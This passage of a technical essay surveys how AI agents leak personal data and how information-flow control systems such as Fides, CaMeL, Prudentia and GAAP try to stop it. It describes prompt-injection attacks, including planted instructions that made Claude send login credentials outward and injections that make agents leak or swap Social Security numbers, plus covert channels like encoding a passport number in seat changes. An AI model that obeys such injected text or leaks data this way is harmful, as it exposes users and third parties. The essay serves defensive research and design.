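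*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites, with 1,080 runs across 180 tasks. In each task, the user's request came with both relevant and irrelevant personal details. In one illustration, a user with diabetes wants cheap glucose test strips, and the emails and chats available to the agent reveal a recent divorce. The agent might type the divorce into the search box, or it might search only for test strips and then click a filter for divorce-party supplies, which also tells the shop about the divorce.

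In tests of agents using GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, disclosures through clicks, scrolling and navigation were five times as common as disclosures through typed text. On Amazon alone, an agent using GPT-4o clicked 1,151 times on something that directly referred to an irrelevant personal detail. Telling the agents to be more careful didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. These models are well behind current ones, and a small model judged the results, so the exact counts are weak evidence. But websites can log any model's clicks, and a check that only scans outgoing text will miss them.

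### The case for a separate class

One reason to treat disclosure separately is that it's hard to undo. Robb could cancel a sale, but he couldn't make a stranger forget where he lives. When Anthropic graded harmful coding sessions from 0 to 10, its example of a 10 was leaking a company's entire source code, while deleting rows from a live database was a 7. Other actions can also be permanent, such as deleting a file with no backup, and a leaked password does little harm if its owner changes it in time. An address or a diagnosis can't be replaced like that, so the argument is strongest for facts about people.

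The recipient also matters more for disclosure than for most other actions. Deleting the only copy of a file does much the same damage whoever asked for it. By contrast, *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data that a patient would expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer. This illustrates contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A permission system can't apply that theory if it records only that the agent read a medical file and sent a message. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) criticises AgentDAM, an earlier benchmark for web agents, for also ignoring the recipient and counting any use of the sensitive data in a task as a leak.

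In the recruiting test, the candidate has the most to lose from the background check but will never see a permission prompt. The coordinator might approve the message out of haste, or because the details seem helpful. Other actions can also hurt outsiders. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to cancel the user's computing job and picked the closest match by name, which might have belonged to someone else. But in that case, the user and the job's owner both want the right job cancelled. When an agent discloses information, the user may benefit from sharing what the other person wants kept private, so the user's consent is weaker evidence that the action is acceptable.

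### Objections to a separate class

A permission system can treat disclosure as a separate class of action without requiring approval for each one. Almost every network request discloses something, so an agent that prompted each time would be unusable. The shopping study supports this, since an agent can't browse a shop without showing the shop what it looks at. File edits are already a class in Claude Code, and auto mode lets most edits inside a project through without review. Rules for disclosures could likewise allow whatever the task plainly needs and stop only when the data or recipient goes beyond that.

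The objection is still partly right, because somebody has to judge what the task needs. A check can find the word "divorced" in a search query, but to flag a click on a party-supplies filter it would have to predict what the shop could infer. For disclosures that small and indirect, it may be better to keep irrelevant data away from the agent. When Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant details by hand before the agent started, task success improved by up to 17.9 percent. So withholding data can help the agent as well as the user, although it's unclear how well software could do this sorting.

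Another objection is that a disclosure is just another side effect, since sending an email adds a message to someone's inbox and sharing a folder changes a setting. Meta's Rule of Two puts changing state and communicating externally under one heading, and Anthropic's default rules for its automatic reviewer have a group called "Destroy or exfiltrate". That grouping works well for stopping a hijacked agent, because the attacker shouldn't be able to delete or steal the user's files, and the system can block both without examining either closely.

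It works less well when the agent is doing legitimate work and the system has to separate good actions from bad ones. Before a command that could discard unfinished work, Anthropic's reviewer receives a record of changes that haven't been saved to the project's history. Before a push, it looks up who can see the destination. Anthropic also added rules on which secrets and confidential information the agent may access and where it may share them. After these additions, the share of synthetic attacks that got past the reviewer fell from 12 to 7 percent in tests with the safety company Apollo Research. That figure combines destructive actions and leaks, so it can't show how much the disclosure rules contributed, but it does suggest that a reviewer needs different facts for different kinds of harm. Whether a designer calls disclosure its own class or a kind of side effect matters less, as long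 as the system collects those facts and also checks steps that look like reading.

Perhaps the most practical objection is that it's simpler to cut off the network. Willison argues that outside communication is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. Permission prompts also fell by 84 percent when Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that denies network access by default. A network block works regardless of why the agent is sending something. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer, but checking whether the user had asked for it would not, since the instruction came from the user.

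OpenAI offers ChatGPT users something similar. Its Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker. Fixed rules, not a model, enforce the limits. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has said the mode isn't meant for everyone, because it makes the product less useful. He recommends it for people at unusual risk.

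Many jobs consist largely of sending things. An agent can't sell a keyboard without writing to buyers or check in for a flight without contacting the airline. Once a designer opens the necessary connection, someone still has to decide which data may go to whom, as in Cowork, where the only connection involved was to Anthropic itself. Network limits also do little about sharing inside an organisation. The hiring manager and the coordinator may use the same email service, so blocking every outside address wouldn't stop an agent from emailing the candidate's background check.

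## How can software track where information goes?

Network restrictions limit which recipients an agent can reach, but not what it sends them. To control both, software needs to know where a piece of text came from when the agent tries to send it. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to each piece of data, copying the label to anything computed from that data, and checking the label wherever the data could leave the system. Researchers developed most of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, largely for military computers and for programs that people wanted to use but didn't trust.

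Ordinary file permissions can't track where information goes. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that they restrict who can open a file but not what happens to its contents afterwards. An owner who relied on permissions alone would have to give access only to programs that never leak the contents, and permissions can't identify those programs.

### Labels and the lattice

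Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave labels a mathematical structure. A → B means that information with label A may flow to a place with label B. A ⊕ B is the label of any value computed from one input labelled A and another labelled B. Write L(x) for the label of x. A program that computes b from the inputs a₁ to aₙ is secure only if

L(a₁) ⊕ L(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ L(aₙ) → L(b)

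Denning derives the rest of the model from the need for consistency. The flow relation has to be transitive, because otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying a to c by copying a to b and then b to c. The operation ⊕ has to be a least upper bound, or join, which means that

A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B

if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

The first line makes the combined label at least as strict as each input's label, and the second makes it no stricter than necessary. A finite set of labels with these properties and a lowest label, for information that may flow anywhere, forms a lattice.

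One of Denning's examples is a database of medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories. Information may flow from label A to label B (A → B) if B includes every category in A, and the join of two labels is their union. A report that draws on medical and financial records can therefore go only to places cleared for both.

In a lattice, a sequence of steps is secure if every step in it is secure. This would help with the recruiting agent that read a candidate's background check and then wrote to the hiring manager, because the message would still carry the background check's restrictions when the agent tried to send it.

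### Confidentiality and integrity

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the groundwork for the best-known confidentiality rules. As Denning restates them, each running program p has a clearance. It may read an object a only if L(a) → L(p), and it may write to an object b only if L(p) → L(b). A program with secret clearance can therefore read unclassified files but can't write to them. The restriction on writing stops programs from leaking what they have read. According to Denning, ADEPT-50, a 1960s time-sharing system, apparently lacked this restriction for existing files, so a program with top-secret clearance could copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one.

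Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) applied the same approach to integrity, meaning how far one can trust data. Its rules keep information from the wrong sources out of places that need to be trustworthy, whereas confidentiality rules keep information from reaching the wrong destinations. This reverses the restrictions on reading and writing, so a trusted program may not read untrusted data and an untrusted program may not write trusted data.

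An agent needs both kinds of label. Typing a passport number into the entry-rules site is a confidentiality failure, while obeying an instruction hidden in an email is an integrity failure. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) shows that an integrity failure doesn't need a hidden instruction, because an agent can pay an invoice exactly as asked but into an account number that an attacker planted. The two labels are independent. For example, an agent can send a public web page to anybody, but it shouldn't let that page determine who receives the user's mail.

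### Labelling the flight check-in

Military labels rank data by secrecy, but a traveller is more likely to think about particular recipients. Let each label therefore be the set of recipients who may have the data. Data may flow to a place with the same recipients or fewer, and a value computed from several inputs may go only to recipients whom every input allows:

A → B if and only if B ⊆ A

A ⊕ B = A ∩ B

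Suppose the traveller's data has these labels:

| Data | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Booking reference | Airline, friend on the same trip |
| Date of birth | Airline, doctor |
| Passport number | Airline |
| Email from the doctor about a heart condition | Doctor |
| Nationality | Anyone |

The check-in form contains the booking reference, date of birth and passport number, so its label is

{airline, friend} ∩ {airline, doctor} ∩ {airline} = {airline}

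The form goes to a destination with the label {airline}. The two match, and the agent can submit the form without asking.

If the form has an optional box for medical needs and the agent fills it in from the doctor's email, the label becomes {airline} ∩ {doctor}, which is empty, so nobody may receive the completed form. Even the doctor may not, because it also contains the passport number. The software has to block the submission or ask the user. The software would also let the agent look up rules by nationality on the entry-rules site but stop it from typing in the passport number, a distinction that a list of allowed domains can't make.

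The boarding pass is harder to label because it comes from outside. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, give incoming data the label of the channel it arrives through, and warn that a careless choice lets data lose its label when it is sent out and read back in. If the software treated everything from the airline's site as public, the passport number could come back on a confirmation page with no restrictions. Labelling the site's pages {airline} avoids this, but then the agent can't send the boarding pass to the friend.

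Software can easily do all of this arithmetic, but someone still has to decide that the doctor may have the date of birth and the friend may not. If a label is wrong, the software will give a wrong answer even if it tracks the label correctly.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what a system has to achieve to count as leaking nothing. One group of users, G, doesn't interfere with another group, G′, if nothing that G does changes what anyone in G′ sees. In symbols,

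G :| G′ if and only if ⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P_G(w)⟧ᵤ for every w and every u in G′

Here w is any sequence of user commands, ⟦w⟧ᵤ is what user u sees after w, and P_G(w) is w with G's commands removed.

For a program with a secret input there is a simpler form, which Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, use. Hold the public inputs fixed and let s(m) be what an observer sees when the secret is m. The program leaks nothing to that observer if

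s(m) = s(n) for all m and n

For the entry-rules site, the comparison is between two runs of the whole check-in with different passport numbers and everything else the same, including any random choices the model makes. The passport number doesn't interfere if the site receives identical requests in both runs. The log of a single run isn't enough to establish this, even if the number appears nowhere in it, because the agent might have behaved differently with another number. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that, in general, confidentiality is a property of all the runs a program could have, not of any single run.

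Noninterference is too strict for most useful software. The airline check-in breaks the rule because what the airline sees changes with the passport number. Even a password checker breaks it, since an attacker learns from a failed login that one guess was wrong.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning separates two ways for information to get from one place to another. In an explicit flow, a program copies the data or computes something directly from it, as in `visible := secret`. In an implicit flow, the data determines which instructions the program runs:

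```
visible := 0
if secret = 1 then visible := 1
```

If the secret is a single bit, `visible` ends up equal to it, even though the program only assigns the constants 0 and 1. A monitor could catch the assignment in the second line by detecting that it depends on a secret condition. But when the secret is 0, that assignment never happens, so the monitor has nothing to check, and `visible` still reveals the secret.

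One might hope to fix this by updating labels as the program runs. Denning shows how that can fail, using an example from the computer scientist J. S. Fenton:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Here a is secret, and b and c start with public labels. If a is true, the program skips the assignment to c, so c stays false and public. The last line then tests a public value and sets b to true. If a is false, c becomes true and gets a secret label, but the last line doesn't run, so b stays false and public. Either way b ends up equal to a, with a label that lets anyone read it.

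Denning's solution was to have a compiler find every variable that a branch could change and raise its label whether or not the branch runs. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, went further and checked the whole program before it started. For each branch, the compiler verifies that information may flow from the condition's label to the label of every variable the branch could change. This can be both safer and more precise than monitoring. It can be more precise because code after the branch runs either way, so running it reveals nothing about the condition, and the compiler can treat it as public again.

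Agents produce implicit flows all the time. The shopping agent that clicked a filter for divorce-party supplies revealed something from its user's emails without sending the shop any of their text. The check-in agent does the same if it ticks a box for wheelchair assistance after reading the doctor's email. No compiler can examine these branches, because they happen inside the model rather than in program code, and the software around the model has access only to its inputs and outputs.

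### Why almost everything ends up sensitive

The safe response is to assume that everything the model has read may have influenced everything it does next. Some early systems treated programs this way. Denning describes one, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, which gave each running program the join of the labels of everything it had read.

The check-in agent's label is {airline, friend} after it reads the booking email and {airline} after it reads the passport scan. If the inbox search also turns up the doctor's email, the label becomes empty, and the agent can no longer send anything to anyone, not even a check-in form with nothing medical in it. The same form would have gone through if the agent had submitted it before searching the inbox again.

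Joining labels can make them stricter but never looser, so the longer a program runs, the more of its data counts as sensitive. Sabelfeld and Myers call this "label creep". They conclude that labelling data purely at run time is too restrictive to be generally useful, because the results end up with labels too strict for their intended use.

Labelling each value separately, instead of the agent's whole conversation, slows the accumulation. This worked for the form above because every box had one known source. It works less well when the model writes a free-text message after reading 20 emails, because nobody can tell which emails shaped the wording. Keeping the doctor's email away from the model would also help, if the software can tell in advance that the task doesn't need it.

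### The confinement problem

Even perfect labels cover only the routes that somebody thought to label. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that none of it reached the program's owner. He noted that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a wrong answer, which gives the customer evidence for a complaint.

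Some of Lampson's examples are straightforward, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others use things not built to carry messages. A program can encode data in the bill it sends the customer, because the owner gets a copy. It can open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open them. Or it can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program can read the message from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel.

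A program that remembers nothing between uses and calls no other program can't leak, but Lampson considered such isolation quite impractical. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested a less demanding alternative, which was to accept some leakage and limit how much data a channel can carry. A bill in a suitably restricted format might carry only a few bits or tens of bits.

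Tens of bits are enough to encode a passport number. Suppose an injected instruction tells the check-in agent to change seats four times on an empty plane with 180 seats. There are more than a billion possible sequences of seats, so the agent's choices could reveal any nine-digit number to somebody watching the seat map. None of the requests contains the number, and each goes to the airline, which may already have it.

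Blocking an action can also leak information. Denning describes a program that deliberately breaks the rules x times so that its owner can learn the secret number x from the record of aborted operations. Her model leaves out covert channels, and Sabelfeld and Myers argue that any guarantee of confidentiality depends on what an attacker can observe. Covert channels matter most when an attacker controls the agent. An agent that merely overshares has no reason to hide a passport number in seat choices, and labels on its ordinary messages would catch much of what it discloses.

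### Declassification

Strict rules forbid too much, so practical systems allow declassification, a deliberate exception that lets labelled data go to a recipient the label excludes. In older military designs, a centrally trusted program made these exceptions. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) instead lets each person make exceptions for their own data.

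Their labels record who set each restriction. The label {Ana: airline} means that Ana owns the data and lets the airline read it. If a document combines Ana's passport number with that of her partner, Ben, its label contains both of their policies:

{Ana: airline; Ben: airline}

A recipient may read the document only if every policy allows it. Suppose a hotel asks for both numbers and Ana agrees. Software acting for her can change the label to {Ana: airline, hotel; Ben: airline}. The hotel still can't read the document, because Ben hasn't agreed.

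In the later version of the model, the formal rule is that a program may change label L₁ to L₂ if

L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

The symbol ⊑ means "at most as restrictive as" and ⊔ is the join. For each person the program acts for, L_A contains a policy that allows no readers. Ana's software can loosen her policy because L_A contains a no-readers policy for her, which makes up for any of her restrictions that L₂ drops. L_A contains no policy for Ben, so L₂ has to keep his restriction in full. The model also lets one person act for another, which would suit a parent checking in a small child.

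This fills a gap in ordinary permission prompts, which require only the user's approval. But it works only if the other person has a policy. The model treats anyone who owns no policy in a label as allowing every reader, so a job candidate whose employer never recorded any restrictions would have no protection.

Myers and Liskov also show how to limit the power to declassify to a small part of a program. In their example, Bob gives his tax data to a program called WebTax, which combines it with its maker's secret database. The intermediate results carry both parties' restrictions, so neither can read them. Before returning the finished form, WebTax removes its maker's restriction, and only the small routine that does this needs the authority to do so. Bob's restriction stays on throughout, so WebTax can't send his data elsewhere. An agent's model could likewise handle a passport number without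 the power to release it, if a small piece of ordinary software held that power. Reading and computing need no approval in Myers and Liskov's scheme, because information leaks only when it leaves through an output channel.

### A user's "yes" as a declassification

When the traveller approves sending the boarding pass to the friend, the software changes {traveller: airline} to {traveller: airline, friend}. The approval is a declassification, and how much it lets the agent disclose depends on how the software interprets it. If the prompt covers only whether the agent may contact a website, approval in effect adds that website as a reader of everything the agent might send there.

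Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for declassification by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. In their scheme, "who" means the person controlling the release. The recipient belongs under "where", which covers both the labels that data may move between and the place in the program where the release happens. A prompt about the passport number could settle each of these narrowly or leave it open:

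| Dimension | A narrow approval | An approval that permits too much |
|---|---|---|
| What | The passport number | "Travel documents", which might include the whole scan |
| Who | The traveller, answering the permission software | The agent, relying on text in a web page |
| Where | The airline, through its check-in form | Any site the agent opens |
| When | Once, after the form asks for the number | Always |

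Controlling one dimension doesn't control the others. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record up to four digits of a credit-card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits are recorded, a few purchases reveal the whole number. An agent's software would likewise have to add up what it has already released to each recipient, instead of judging each message alone.

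The "what" can also be smaller than a whole piece of data. If a seat has a minimum age, the airline needs to know only whether the traveller is old enough. Sabelfeld and Sands express such partial releases by weakening noninterference. For two dates of birth m and n, the rule becomes

if old_enough(m) = old_enough(n), then s(m) = s(n)

The airline may learn only whether the traveller is above or below the age limit. Approving a prompt to confirm the traveller's age group would disclose much less than approving one to send the date of birth.

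Prompt injection complicates the "who" dimension because an attacker may have chosen what the user is asked to approve. For example, a hidden instruction could make the agent propose sending the itinerary to "Maria", with the attacker's address behind the name. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a condition called robust declassification, under which an attacker who interferes with a system learns no more than one who only watches. To meet this condition, the software would need an integrity label on the address as well as a confidentiality label on the itinerary, so that an untrusted email couldn't determine the recipient. Showing the full address would at least give the user a chance to notice that it isn't Maria's.

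Approval for one item also mustn't hide the release of another, a principle Sabelfeld and Sands call non-occlusion. If the recruiting coordinator approves "an update on the candidate", the software shouldn't treat that as permission to include the background check. It could show the exact message and send only that text, or it could keep enforcing the background check's label and request approval that specifically names it.

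Sabelfeld and Sands leave out "why" because they think the reason for a release belongs to the design of an application, before anyone writes code. A general-purpose agent has no designer who anticipated each task, so the reason has to come from the user's request or from the prompt. Labels can't stop the airline from using the passport number for another reason, because the software has no control over the number after sending it.

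## Does information-flow control work for AI agents?

Labels are easy to track when a program names the inputs to each step. A language model instead computes each word from its whole context, meaning all the text it has received so far, and the software around it can't determine which parts affected the word. After an agent has read the booking email, the passport scan and the doctor's email, any of them may have influenced what it writes next.

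The safe rule is to give the output the join of the labels of everything in the context. If the context contains the messages m₁ to mₙ, then

L(output) = L(m₁) ⊕ … ⊕ L(mₙ)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from this rule and mentions a way to loosen it that other researchers proposed. Software works out which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have a looser label because the model wrote it without seeing the other messages. Fides, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead keeps text with restrictive labels away from the model that plans the task.

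### Fides: hiding text from the planning model

Fides gives each piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the tool's policy. Two policies do most of the work:

- Trusted action: the agent may make the call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

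With these checks alone, a single email from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted, and the agent could take no important action afterwards. So when a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The flight check-in might then go like this:

1. The agent searches the inbox. Fides stores the text of the booking email as `email_1`.
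2. The planning model asks a second, quarantined model to find the booking reference in `email_1`. The quarantined model can't call any tools, so it can't carry out an instruction hidden in the email.
3. Fides stores the answer as `reference_1`, with the same label as the email.
4. The planning model calls the check-in tool with `reference_1`, and Fides fills in the real value just before the call.

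Sometimes the planning model has to learn something from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An injected instruction won't fit in one bit, so a policy may let the planning model see the answer. But that answer can still decide something important, such as whether a confidential draft leaves an organisation, an example given by Zhou and Zhang. Restricting the answer's format doesn't give its source the authority to make that decision.

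Fides guarantees only that explicit flows follow the policy. An implicit flow, such as the request for wheelchair assistance, can still reveal secret information. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible step after a step that might have read a secret.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent. Using Fides to hide text without enforcing its policies reduced this to 21, and enforcing them reduced it to zero. With the protection, completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 98.8 to 52.5 percent in banking and from 93.3 to 47.6 percent in Slack.

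The zero result also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but nobody has a list of the fields that attacks will use in a real inbox.

### CaMeL: making the model write a program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, gets more precise labels by having the model write code. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any tool results, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text when the program runs. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. A much simplified program for the check-in might be:

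```
email  = search_inbox("flight tomorrow")
ref    = extract(email, "booking reference")
scan   = open_file("passport scan")
number = extract(scan, "passport number")
check_in(ref, number)
```

The interpreter records that `ref` came from the email and `number` from the scan. If the program also opened the doctor's email, the label on the check-in form wouldn't change, because neither value in the form came from that email. An agent with one label for its whole context couldn't submit the form after opening the doctor's email.

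The drawback is that the model has to write its whole program before it sees any results. It can't open a file and carry out a task the user has written there, because it would have to read the file before it could write the rest of the program. Each tool also needs its own policy, and Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing every policy correctly and completely.

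### Prudentia: letting the user lift a block

A strict policy sometimes blocks something the user wants. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on Fides to make such blocks less common and give the user a way to get past them. Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so it can look for a plan that complies. It also requires the model to justify revealing a hidden variable and to list the tool calls planned afterwards.

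When the planning model needs to read untrusted text, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse it, which means declaring it trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. Endorsing the email takes one prompt, whereas if the model read it without an endorsement, the user would have to approve each of the ten resulting actions. But endorsement is also riskier, since any injected instruction that the user overlooked in the email would count as trusted too.

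Prudentia has no matching shortcut for confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a general option to declassify data because whether private information may be disclosed depends so much on the situation. Instead, the user approves individual calls, and Prudentia doesn't save those decisions as policy for later tasks.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2 percent of AgentDojo tasks and needed an average of 19.2 approvals for the whole benchmark, while Fides completed 75.7 percent and needed 36.8. With the older o3-mini and no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent and Fides 50.1 percent. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless calls and stop malicious ones, so the approval counts measure how often a person has to answer, not how well they answer.

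As tested, this approach does little about oversharing. A tool call that sends data passes the check if it satisfies either policy, so an agent acting in a trusted context can send data to someone who isn't a permitted reader. For example, the recruiting agent's update to the hiring manager, which included details from a background check, would pass if the record came from a trusted company system, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can require both policies, which would stop the message.

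### GAAP: permission for each disclosure

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, April 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system that aims only to make sure that each piece of the user's private data goes to recipients the user has permitted. GAAP doesn't try to keep untrusted data from influencing the agent. It assumes that an attacker may control everything the model writes, see everything the model receives, and run some of the services the agent contacts.

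Like CaMeL, GAAP makes the model write a program and analyses how data moves through it. Four other parts supply what the analysis needs.

The first is a private-data store, which holds values under names such as "date of birth". The model sees the names but not the values, so it can write a program that uses the date of birth without having access to it. If the program needs something that isn't in the store, GAAP prompts the user to enter it. GAAP treats the names as public, and the user can refuse to add one that would reveal private information, such as the name of a medicine.

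The second is a database of permissions. Each entry pairs a data item with a recipient and is marked "allow" or "deny". The database starts empty because people have different data, contacts and preferences. When the user answers a prompt, GAAP saves the answer unless the user allows the disclosure just once. The user can revoke a permission later.

The third is a disclosure log, which records each item sent, the recipient, the time and the tool call responsible. GAAP uses the log to recognise data that comes back. If the agent gave the airline a passport number last week, a confirmation page from the airline may contain it today, so GAAP treats the page as possibly containing the number, even in a new task. Fides and Prudentia do not track earlier disclosures in this way.

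The fourth is a set of annotations for outside services. Some identify the real recipient of a call, such as the address an email is sent to. GAAP can then request the user's permission to send one file to one address, instead of permission to share all their files with everyone the email service can reach. Other annotations list data that a service never returns. A food-ordering service may repeat the user's order but not their password, so GAAP needn't treat every order confirmation as if it contained the password.

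Stanley and colleagues also use a flight check-in as their main example. For the traveller in the earlier sections, it would go roughly like this:

1. GAAP sends the model the request, the available tools and the names in the private-data store.
2. The model writes a program that checks the traveller in.
3. GAAP works out which private items could reach each tool call in the program.
4. The program runs until it is about to contact the airline. GAAP looks for a permission for each item in the call and asks the traveller about any that are missing.
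5. If the traveller agrees, GAAP makes the call, logs the disclosures and labels whatever the airline returns.

The check in step 4 is simple to state. Let D(c) be the set of private items that may have influenced the data in call c, and let r be the recipient. GAAP allows the call only if

P(d, r) = allow for every d in D(c)

where P is the database of permissions. The next time the traveller checks in with the same airline, the passport number and date of birth already have permissions, and GAAP asks only about new items such as the booking reference. If the program tries to send the passport number to the entry-rules site, GAAP has no permission for that pair and stops to ask.

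Under plain labels, the boarding pass from the airline's site could go only to the airline, but GAAP can ask whether the friend may have it. However, GAAP has to treat the pass as containing everything the airline has received, unless an annotation rules that out. It may therefore ask whether the friend can have the passport number even when the pass doesn't show one.

GAAP also treats the model's provider as a recipient. The program runs where the agent runs, often on the user's machine, so the passport number can go from the store to the airline without the provider receiving it. Some tasks require the model to read private text, for example to follow instructions in a file. GAAP then prompts for permission to share the file with the provider, and the model writes another program based on what it has read. CaMeL can't do this, because it allows only one program per task.

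### How GAAP performed

Stanley and colleagues put together 20 tasks, such as ordering food, emailing feedback scores and filling in a tax form. The agent could use 48 tools from ten services. They compared GAAP with an unprotected agent and two systems that rely on a model's judgement. In one, a judge model reads the full context and approves or blocks each tool call. In the other, Conseca, a separate model writes the rules for each call, using only trusted information and without seeing the user's prompt or the agent's context. All of them used GPT-5.

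Three injected attacks were each meant to make the agent leak a phone number or a US Social Security number (SSN). Each percentage below is the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded, out of those where it could apply.

| Attack | Tasks where it could apply | Unprotected agent | Judge model | Conseca | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSN-leak: add the SSN to every tool call | 100% | 75% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
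| Phone-leak: put the phone number at the start of every email | 38.9% | 100% | Blocked some | Blocked some | 0% |
| SSN-swap: use the SSN wherever the task calls for the phone number | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SSN-swap defeated both systems that depend on a model's judgement because the result looked normal. The user had asked the agent to send a phone number, and the email contained a string of digits in the right place. Conseca didn't have the context to detect that the digits were wrong. The judge model had context showing that the value came from the entry called "SSN", but it still approved the email. GAAP tracks which entry the program took the value from instead of examining the digits, so it checks whether the recipient may have the SSN.

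SSN-swap could apply to only about two of the 20 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how often model judges miss such swaps. GAAP's zeros are less surprising because they follow from its design, as long as the software works correctly and the user refuses the request. The swap succeeds if the user has already allowed that recipient to have the SSN or approves the request without reading it.

The next table gives the share of tasks each system completed without an attack. Stanley and colleagues tested CaMeL only on AgentDojo.

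| System | 20 tasks | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| GAAP | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| Judge model | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Conseca | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| CaMeL, one attempt | not tested | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, up to ten attempts | not tested | 71.0% |

The loss on the 20 tasks is small, but GAAP's designers created those tasks. The drop of 15.5 percentage points on AgentDojo matters more. CaMeL scored the same as GAAP with one attempt and did better with ten, which suggests that much of the loss comes from having to write a working program on the first try. Retrying is risky, though, because a program that fails halfway may already have sent an email, and the retry could send it again.

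The systems that use a model as a judge also failed tasks, for stranger reasons. In one run, the judge allowed Wikipedia queries about five former US presidents and then blocked the one about Barack Obama. It also rejected a harmless request for weather alerts, possibly because of the word "alert".

GAAP requested 55 permissions over the 20 tasks, combined into 39 interruptions, or about two per task. When the researchers cleared the saved permissions after each task, GAAP needed 85 permissions in 58 interruptions. Saving permissions therefore helped even though the tasks varied, and it would presumably help more for someone who checks in with the same airline every week. Conseca prompted the user only about five times but gave much weaker protection. GAAP took 13 percent longer than the unprotected agent on average but cost less to run, at $0.52 against $0.67 for the 20 tasks.

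### What the guarantee depends on

GAAP protects data in its store and data that tools return, but not data that the user types into the request. It relies on users writing "use my passport number" instead of the number itself. Many will probably forget, especially since they would paste the number into an ordinary chatbot. Fides has a similar gap because it labels the user's messages as public by default. Stanley and colleagues suggest either removing private data from requests with additional software, which the user would have to trust, or asking permission to share the request itself.

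The annotations also have to be correct. If an airline's confirmation page is wrongly annotated as never containing the passport number, GAAP will let the agent forward the page to someone who shouldn't have the number. Stanley and colleagues hope that an open-source community will write and check the annotations, and GAAP makes worst-case assumptions about a service that has none. But a correct annotation can become wrong when a tool's behavior changes. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service, a disclosure nobody has approved, while its name and arguments stay the same.

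An approval's breadth depends on how the annotations define the recipient. If GAAP had handled Matt Robb's keyboard sale and an annotation had treated Facebook Marketplace as one recipient, a saved permission for his home address would have covered every buyer. An annotation that identified the individual buyer would have led to a new prompt for each one. The data item can also be too broad. GAAP labels a file by its location, so permission to share a passport scan covers everything on the page.

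A permission defined only by data item and recipient also leaves out the purpose of the disclosure and the person the data is about. An airline with permission to receive a date of birth can get it again for a marketing survey without a new prompt. If a parent stores a daughter's passport number, GAAP prompts the parent for permission to share it, as it would for the parent's own number.

Finally, GAAP controls only disclosure. An injected instruction can still make the agent delete files or order the wrong meal, as long as no private data goes to a recipient without permission. GAAP could run alongside a system like Fides to cover these actions too, but the user would then have to deal with two sets of restrictions.

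### Asking the person the data is about

FlowSeal, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), involves the data's owner in access decisions. Each protected record has a label identifying its owner, based on facts such as who sent an email or who has access to a document. The agent can request access to a record for a particular recipient and purpose, and FlowSeal refers the request to the owner.

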